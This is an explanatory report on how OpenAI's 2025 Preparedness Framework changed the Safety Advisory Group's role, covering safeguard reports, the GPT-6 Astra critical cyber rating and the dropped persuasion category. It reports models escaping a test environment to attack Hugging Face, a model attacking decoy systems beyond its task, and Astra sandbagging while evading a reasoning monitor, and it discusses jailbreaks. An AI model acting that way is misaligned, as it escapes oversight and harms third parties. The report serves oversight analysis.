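# How OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework changed the work of its Safety Advisory Group

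## What the Safety Advisory Group is and who can overrule it

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal OpenAI committee whose members come from different parts of the company. It reviews the evidence on how dangerous a new AI model could be, then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to release the model and with what protections. The group works under the Preparedness Framework, a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself and published. The framework lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI measures in its models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and describes what the company will do when a model acquires them.

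OpenAI has published two versions of the Preparedness Framework. The first, marked "Beta", came out on 18 December 2023 (the "2023 framework" from here on). Version 2 replaced it on 15 April 2025 and gave the SAG the new job of judging whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are good enough. In a separate May 2026 document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still rating models under the framework on 1 September 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*, its assessment of a model named Astra. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun rewriting the framework by August.

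### The 2023 procedure

OpenAI (2023) opened the original framework by saying that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It also presented the framework as one way to meet voluntary safety commitments it had made that July. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had wanted a guide for recognising new capabilities and planning its response as they emerged, and had written one well before its models came close to dangerous levels of capability.

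Under the procedure, OpenAI first rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself without people. On the cybersecurity scale, a low-rated model helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A medium-rated model makes a skilled operator much faster at key tasks, and OpenAI suggested twice as fast as the threshold. A high-rated model can, for example, find valuable flaws in well-defended targets and show how to exploit them with no human help. A critical-rated model can do this for previously unknown flaws of every severity, across all software. OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

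A scorecard recorded two ratings per area for each model. For the "pre-mitigation" rating, testers looked for the worst case, using prompts tailored to the danger and versions of the model trained further for the particular misuse, with no protections in place. For the "post-mitigation" rating, they ran the same tests with the model's protections on. OpenAI intended to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

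Fixed limits followed from the scorecard, and a bad rating in a single area was enough to trigger them:

- OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below after mitigations.
- It could go on developing a model only if it rated high or below after mitigations, with an exception for work that made the model safer.
- A model that rated high or critical before mitigations required tighter security, so that nobody could steal it and strip off the protections.

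When a model rated high for cyberattacks without protections, OpenAI could add some, test again and release it if the second rating came down to medium. The company noted that restricting access to trusted users might count as a protection.

The Preparedness team did the testing and kept the scorecard. Every month it was to send a report to the SAG, OpenAI Leadership and the board of directors, with the latest evidence and any protective steps it proposed. The SAG weighed each proposal, and its chair forwarded it to leadership with suggested next steps and reasons, copying in the board. The team could ask for a faster review if a danger was urgent.

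The limits were strict in one respect, because OpenAI could not release a model rated above medium. But changes to the scorecard went through this same chain, which ended with leadership, so the people who wanted to release a model also had the final say on whether it counted as medium.

### Appointment, powers and the missing veto

The SAG's formal position hardly changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the members and the chair. Terms last a year, and leadership may reappoint people for continuity. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, and OpenAI describes no vote. The group makes recommendations to leadership, which decides. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's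 *Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats this rule almost word for word from the 2023 version.

Within those limits, version 2 gave the SAG more to do. The group oversees how well OpenAI designs and follows the framework. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a given ability could lead to mass harm. It can also ask for deeper testing or bring in outside experts. For each release that the framework covers, it reviews a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a second report on those safeguards.

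Neither version of the Preparedness Framework names the group's members, and there appears to be no public list of them. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years and had led the group for about two months. She may no longer be chair, given the one-year terms and OpenAI's stated plan to rotate the position.

Critics of the framework object that a group in this position cannot stop a release. This is a fair reading of the text. The SAG advises the people who appoint it, and they can overrule it or proceed without asking it. A chair who recommended against a launch would have no formal way to delay it. The strongest counterargument based on the SAG alone is that overruling it leaves a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and its reasoning.

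OpenAI describes the board as the check on leadership. Under both versions of the framework, the board can review leadership's decisions and, where necessary, reverse them or order a different course. In 2023, oversight belonged to the whole board. OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board in May 2024, and version 2 made the committee responsible for reviewing decisions and requiring reports, while the full board kept the power to reverse decisions. The committee had an obvious weakness in its first few months because Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it and helped oversee decisions that were his to make. He left the committee in September 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

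The committee has since grown more independent, and probably stronger. It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and its remit covers all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four that could halt a release, which is more authority than version 2 spells out for the committee. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on AI standards, was named to the committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

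That arrangement dates from OpenAI's restructuring in late 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed the restructuring, considers the most important concession to be that directors of the new for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Directors who thought a release unsafe could therefore reverse it, and would have a duty not to let it pass for commercial reasons. They would still need to learn of the problem in time, and version 2 does less than its predecessor to ensure that they would.

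### What OpenAI dropped and what it added

OpenAI gave four reasons for revising the framework in April 2025. Its models were about to become capable of contributing to severe harm, so safeguards would need much more planning. Advances in reasoning models let it release more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace. More companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI wanted to share its current thinking with them. It had also learned from more than a year of its own and other developers' practice. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised a sharper focus on specific risks, stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on governance.

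The governance provisions changed as follows.

| | 2023 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | Monthly report from the Preparedness team to the SAG, leadership and the board | No monthly report; the SAG receives reports release by release |
| Papers for the board | The board receives documentation without having to ask, and a copy of each case | The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
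| Appointments to the SAG | Leadership appoints, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the test results and mitigations | Outside testing if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and testers are available; regular outside audits of security controls |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | Lower priority, in favour of continuous adversarial testing |
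| Internal records | Reports and decisions visible inside OpenAI, with redactions | OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning; employees may request a summary |
| Review of the framework | No fixed interval | At least once a year |

OpenAI announced only one of the losses, that of the safety drills, in the change log at the back of version 2. The log has no entry for the monthly report, the audits of test results or the consultation on appointments, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice that these were dropped.

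The changes to reporting matter most because only the board can overrule leadership. Under the 2023 framework, directors would have seen the evidence every month, and the SAG's recommendation whenever its chair sent one up. Under version 2, they can ask for the same material, but they have to know there is something to ask about, and the request goes to leadership, whose decisions they are supposed to check. The committee may well receive everything it wants, but the framework no longer guarantees that it will.

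The additions are smaller than they first appear. A written record of the SAG's reasoning helps anyone who later has to judge a decision. But letting employees request a summary is arguably a step back, because the 2023 framework promised to make the reports and decisions themselves visible within the company. Two other additions are clearer gains. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework through a set procedure, and OpenAI promises to investigate them. The company also promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, at least for major releases.

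The audits have since returned in another form. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, had urged the company to keep its promise to these outside assessors. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, was addressed to the SAG and the board's committee, among others.

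### Who prepares the evidence

The SAG relies on information from others. In 2023 OpenAI specified that the Preparedness team ran the tests, watched for new kinds of risk, forecast how known risks would develop and wrote the monthly report. Version 2 does not mention the team. The SAG receives reports, but OpenAI does not specify who compiles them. The company had already begun to divide the work among more teams. In April 2025 its spokesperson said that the SAG was now responsible for governance, while several teams shared the testing and the safeguards.

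OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, merging its safety and research organisations under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The timing drew attention because OpenAI had disclosed shortly before that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

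OpenAI denies the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, where Constantin (2026) had covered the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. The two accounts largely agree that senior staff divided by subject do the work, but they differ on whether those staff still form a team.

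Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI has in effect replied that Jain does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave a different defence of the reorganisation. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Closer contact could well give the SAG better evidence, since the people who build a model know most about it, but it could also make that evidence less independent. The SAG has no investigators of its own to check the evidence and can only ask for more tests and outside opinions.

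## The new task: two reports and a judgement on safeguards

Version 2 calls the SAG's two reports the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report replaced the 2023 scorecard. The Safeguards Report was new in April 2025, and so was the SAG's task of deciding, after reading it, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

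### From threat model to recommendation

The SAG's work begins before there is an AI model to judge. Version 2 has three "Tracked Categories", the areas in which OpenAI tests every covered release: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, the group approves a threat model with two thresholds, High and Critical. An AI model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one from start to finish without human help.

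The group also decides whether the framework covers a release when this is unclear. The framework applies to any new or updated release that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major agents that only its own staff use. An old model can also come under review again when it gains a new feature.

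Before a covered release, staff run automated tests on the model at its most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go into the Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has reached High or Critical, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. OpenAI calls the finding a holistic judgement, so the SAG can rate a model High despite weak test results, and the text does not rule out the reverse.

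A High rating means that OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could come about, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure them and how effective they need to be. The Safeguards Report should then contain:

- the routes to severe harm, each matched to its safeguards and security controls
- details of how well those safeguards work
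- an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place
- any notable limitations of this information.

The SAG weighs the safeguards alongside the model's capabilities, the risks described in the threat model, and the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have released. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Leadership then decides. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That wording encourages the SAG to fix problems with a launch rather than oppose it. The closest the group comes to advising against a launch is finding the safeguards insufficient and suggesting changes.

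### Why OpenAI stopped re-testing the safeguarded model

OpenAI's 2023 method was to repeat the capability tests with the protections switched on. The company called this a "flawed approach" in the change log to version 2 but did not say what the flaw was.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety claims, gave the explanation in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He argued that safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, as a capability test does, but are much weaker against users who "jailbreak" a model by crafting prompts to get around its refusals. A model could therefore pass the second round of tests and still be dangerous when used by the people OpenAI was most worried about.

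The old method also missed protections outside the model. A capability test cannot measure how quickly investigators ban an account, or whether a customer is who they claim to be. Version 2 instead goes route by route. For each plausible known way in which a malicious user could cause severe harm, OpenAI has to establish at least one of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
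- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, automated systems and staff stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

OpenAI suggests different evidence for each claim. For robustness, it might measure how much effort red-teamers need for each successful jailbreak. For monitoring, it might measure how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, or how easily a tester can open several accounts unnoticed.

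This method is better but harder for outsiders to check. Under the 2023 rule, anyone who saw a published rating of "high" could have known that the model should not be released. Under version 2, outsiders have to assess an argument, and OpenAI publishes only a summary of it.

### ChatGPT agent

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. It was released in July 2025. The SAG recommended that rating although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT agent*, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that steps that each looked minor could together take a model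 past it.

The test results left room for judgement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But the agent scored below the median expert at correcting errors in laboratory protocols. Seven specialists who spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

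For the threat model, OpenAI and outside experts traced the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They concluded that an attacker would need to keep probing the AI model for weeks or months, which gives safeguards more than one chance to work.

OpenAI's case for robustness began with training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on "dual-use" topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Two more AI systems then checked all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model decided whether an answer was safe to show. Training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. The classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught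 about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set.

Usage monitoring appears in the card as "enforcement". Automated systems and human reviewers looked for people trying to create a biological threat, and OpenAI could ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. Trust-based access was not part of the argument. OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted customers *more* detailed answers on dual-use topics. The card's third claim, "access control", concerns security against theft of the version of the model that does not refuse. The argument that the safeguards prevented misuse therefore rested on robustness and usage monitoring, which version 2 of the framework allows.

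The SAG found that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Multiplying the published error rates suggests that about 2% of the red-teamers' hard prompts would have got past both training and monitoring. This figure is only illustrative, because the rates come from different test sets, a prompt that gets past one layer may well get past the next, and an attacker can try many times. Even a reliable figure would not settle whether the safeguards were sufficient, because version 2 gives no level to compare it with.

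### How much is sufficient

This is Stein-Perlman's main objection. He thought version 2 had a more sensible structure than its predecessor, but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anyone would want a dangerous model's safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk, so the phrase does not separate strong safeguards from weak ones. He also found the thresholds vague, since High capability in biology could mean enabling one novice in ten thousand to make a weapon, or all of them. In a later post, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he wished OpenAI would say whether it claimed to have met its High standard for security, though he thought such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

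Leaving out an overall number is defensible, because nobody has good data on how often AI would help someone carry out a biological attack. A limit of, say, one in a million would be mostly guesswork. OpenAI also commits to setting an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, so the Safeguards Report should contain some numbers. But for individual safeguards, OpenAI can measure how often red-teamers succeed and how long it takes to catch them, so it could have put minimum standards for both in the framework.

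A stricter standard would help little if the safeguards failed under sustained attack, and there is reason to worry that they would. The measures OpenAI lists for High are largely stronger versions of familiar ones, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, and nobody knows how to make them withstand every attacker. They may only delay harm. They also address only the routes to harm that OpenAI has thought of, and this limitation will matter more as models become able to find routes that people have missed.

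In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, probably exist for any model of this type. It aims to make them slow and difficult to find. Stein-Perlman was less worried about misuse than this might suggest, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurred. That is more reassuring for hacking than for biological weapons, because the first successful biological attack could be catastrophic.

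### Whether the framework guarantees anything

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what version 2 obliges anyone to do. They used affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible for different people. They sorted provisions of the framework by how strongly each pushes OpenAI's leadership, the SAG or the board's committee towards an action. "Allow" is the weakest category, followed by "encourage", "request" and "demand". Only demands and their opposite, refusals, leave no way around them. The researchers also compared OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories.

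Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI requires evaluation of no risks and requests it for only a small minority, leaving 21 of the 24 categories as lower priorities. They also found that it encourages the release of models with "medium" capability for severe harm, because its safeguards begin at High, and that it allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, particularly if other developers do so. They concluded that reducing these risks will require stronger governance than industry self-regulation.

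The first finding is weaker than it sounds because much of the gap reflects a difference in purpose. The repository includes discrimination, inequality and environmental damage, while OpenAI limits this framework to severe harm and deals with many lesser harms elsewhere. The second finding does not mean that version 2 loosened the rule, since the 2023 framework also permitted release at medium risk.

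No voluntary policy could pass the test for a "demand". Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which would be equally true of a much stricter one. Their finding about the chief executive is the most useful, because OpenAI could have written that provision differently, for example by requiring the board's consent before leadership overruled a finding that safeguards were insufficient. A policy that cannot compel a company may still influence what it does, and in August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the framework's strictest provision.

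### GPT-6 Astra and the promised rewrite

OpenAI left part of version 2 unfinished. It described safeguards for High, but for Critical it wrote only that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Sixteen months later it had a model that might already be there:

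- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August:** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It also promised to "evolve" the framework.
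- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Solid evidence supported the rating. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, without expert guidance. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

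OpenAI had to address harm from malicious users and harm from the model acting without authorisation. For malicious users, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

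Other results in the system card were worse. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and OpenAI relies on that reasoning to monitor it. When testers told both models to underperform on a set of questions and avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always. OpenAI regards the model's good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But its evidence of good behaviour comes largely from tests. Stein-Perlman warned in 2025 that such tests cannot provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming, because it might misbehave only rarely and only after release. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

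Neither the 1 September announcement nor the launch post, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions the SAG. The system card's introduction to the safeguards says that the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's "recommendation" and leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient". The card for ChatGPT agent had said that the SAG itself found the safeguards sufficient. The sentence about Astra probably means that the group and leadership agreed, but it does not explicitly say what the group recommended.

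OpenAI arguably followed the framework's text. It acted while the Critical rating was still a possibility. Version 2 requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and during August the company set out requirements for isolating Astra, encrypting it and monitoring its use of tools. It stopped work that did not comply and kept its largest run on hold. By OpenAI's estimate, monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

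The case against starts with the word "halt", which on a plain reading means that development should have stopped and resumed only once the standard existed. Instead, work on Astra continued wherever it met the new controls, even though OpenAI was still defining and introducing some of them. The two-week pause does not meet that requirement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause alongside the commitment to stop at Critical, but OpenAI says it came after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI has also described only the measures it took for one model, not a standard that outsiders could apply to the next one.

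Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the revision was under way, but OpenAI released Astra under the existing thresholds. On 22 September it was still using them to rate two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the finished revision by early December.

On balance, OpenAI complied with the halt on a lenient reading, but did not rewrite the framework as soon as it had expected to. The delay was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had only "expected" to update the framework. But writing the standard early was meant to settle it before a finished model was waiting for release. Instead, OpenAI worked out what would be sufficient for Astra in the 27 days between its first warning and the launch.

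## The shorter list of tracked risks and the reaction to it

The SAG judges safeguards only against the dangers that OpenAI tracks, and in April 2025 the company shortened that list. Several critics objected to the removal of persuasion because OpenAI would no longer test models for dangerous persuasive ability before release. OpenAI also changed how it treats models that can work alone for long periods. That change drew less notice, but it led to a legal complaint ten months later.

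### Where each category went

| 2023 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical and biological threats | Tracked Category, with priority for biology |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category |
| Model autonomy: speeding up AI research | Tracked Category, "AI Self-improvement" |
| Model autonomy: acting alone, surviving and self-copying | Two Research Categories, "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" |
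| Persuasion | Removed |
| "Unknown unknowns" | Removed |
| Low and medium risk levels | Removed |

A Research Category is an area that OpenAI studies because it might contribute to severe harm, but that does not meet the company's criteria for tracking. Version 2 has two more Research Categories. "Sandbagging" means performing worse on a test than in real use, and "Undermining Safeguards" includes deceiving the people or systems that supervise a model. OpenAI tested for deception under its persuasion category in 2023, so part of that earlier category remains in Version 2.

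OpenAI demoted nuclear risk because the expertise needed to build a weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It split up model autonomy because it saw self-improvement as a separate danger, in which AI capabilities could grow too fast for people to follow. It did not track the other two parts of autonomy because it considered their threat models too immature. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted the nuclear change but strongly disliked the demotion of autonomy. He cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were already close to being able to replicate themselves.

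Version 2 also lowers the threshold for Critical in cybersecurity, from exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" to exploiting them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It raises the threshold in biology in one respect, since a model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon now counts as High instead of Critical. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the new biological definitions made more sense.

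Mowshowitz was much more worried about self-improvement. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At that speed, a new generation of models might arrive every four weeks. He calculated that OpenAI would be at least three generations ahead before it could confirm the second condition. He acknowledged that this condition is only a backstop to the first, but thought the first was also set very high.

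OpenAI had called its 2023 list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continually for new ones. Version 2 includes only a periodic review of the categories, and its change log does not mention the removal of "unknown unknowns". Mowshowitz objected that the company would now respond to a danger only after identifying it. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because the item "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". If he is right, the SAG lost little in practice, although OpenAI could have revived the search it had neglected.

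OpenAI said it had not used the low and medium levels in its preparedness work. Mowshowitz conceded this but missed having a scale. Readers could see from the old ratings that a model had moved from low to medium, whereas a model below High now has no rating.

### Five criteria, applied to persuasion

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal route from frontier AI to severe harm.
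- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it once the process had begun.

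OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not specify which criteria they fail. Its 2023 definitions of persuasion risk allow a rough check. A model reached High if its content was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

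The High and Critical levels of persuasion are both net new. Gifted human campaigners existed in 2021, but AI could do similar work at almost no cost. It is also easy to imagine Critical persuasion leading to severe harm, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could manipulate people with access to weapons or power stations. The case for severe harm is weaker at High, because a stolen election is a grave harm but does not in itself kill thousands of people.

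Both levels are hard to measure. Experimenters can measure whether a conversation changes people's opinions, as researchers at Cornell and MIT did when they showed that chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories. But such a change is a poor guide to whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and nobody could ethically run a realistic test of the Critical level.

The definition of severe harm cannot explain much of the change. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals". OpenAI has since made "many" more precise, but it tracked persuasion under a very similar definition for 16 months.

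Mowshowitz thought the fifth criterion was the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out. He accepted the reasoning behind it, that society can deal with some harms after they begin, but he objected that persuasion might keep society from responding. People whom an AI had persuaded would not want to undo what it had done, and it could also persuade them that it was harmless. He thought this could begin well below the Critical level.

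Mowshowitz's scenario is speculative, but OpenAI wrote the framework to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. His argument also shows that the fifth criterion is hard to apply to persuasion, because a harm can be remedied only if people remain willing to remedy it. Even if persuasion fails the criteria, that does not explain why OpenAI left it out of the Research Categories, which exist for capabilities that fail those criteria.

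Under the 2023 rules, a persuasion rating above medium after mitigations would have blocked a release, but under version 2 the SAG does not rule on persuasion. The group receives the results of periodic reviews of Research Categories and can recommend changes to OpenAI's practices or to the framework, but the framework does not give it even this role for persuasion.

### Critics, defenders and the law

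OpenAI said its other policies would address persuasion risks. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigates influence operations. It also said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

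Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions from other specialists. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk of persuasion as models became more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their own rules just as their models came close to posing them.

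An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, found the removal of persuasion reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon, so terms of service are a sensible way to handle it. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal "seems right". He was somewhat concerned about models manipulating or deceiving people, but less about them changing people's opinions, which had been OpenAI's focus. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe took no side. He described persuasion as moving from a core risk to a matter for society, regulators or OpenAI's usage rules, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

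The defenders have the better argument on propaganda. An influence operation uses accounts that OpenAI can find and ban, and much of its effect depends on how people distribute the content, which a laboratory test would miss. Radsch's examples are serious, but many of them fall below the framework's threshold for harm, and OpenAI could address them elsewhere. Monitoring for malicious users is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, because in his scenario the model manipulates its users.

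OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it listed "harmful manipulation" among four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The definition covers election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The company published three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, and it called its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It still preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The SAG has a role again, at least on paper, because its recommendations inform OpenAI's written case that a model's risks are acceptable.

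The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had not followed this document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had published no tier ratings for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. That defence has some basis, because OpenAI promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But Forlini's report suggests that OpenAI has not yet published an assessment of manipulation, even though it has put that risk back on a list.

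### Narrower testing

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had a different complaint about the April 2025 revision. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Overall, he was still happy to see an update.

The text largely supports him. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A footnote adds that a fine-tuned version of a model rated below High will "ordinarily" need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly.

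This makes some sense, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, while OpenAI controls access to a model on its own servers. Under Version 2, letting customers fine-tune an existing model can also require a new review. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. The revision therefore changed little in practice, but critics can no longer hold the company to the promise.

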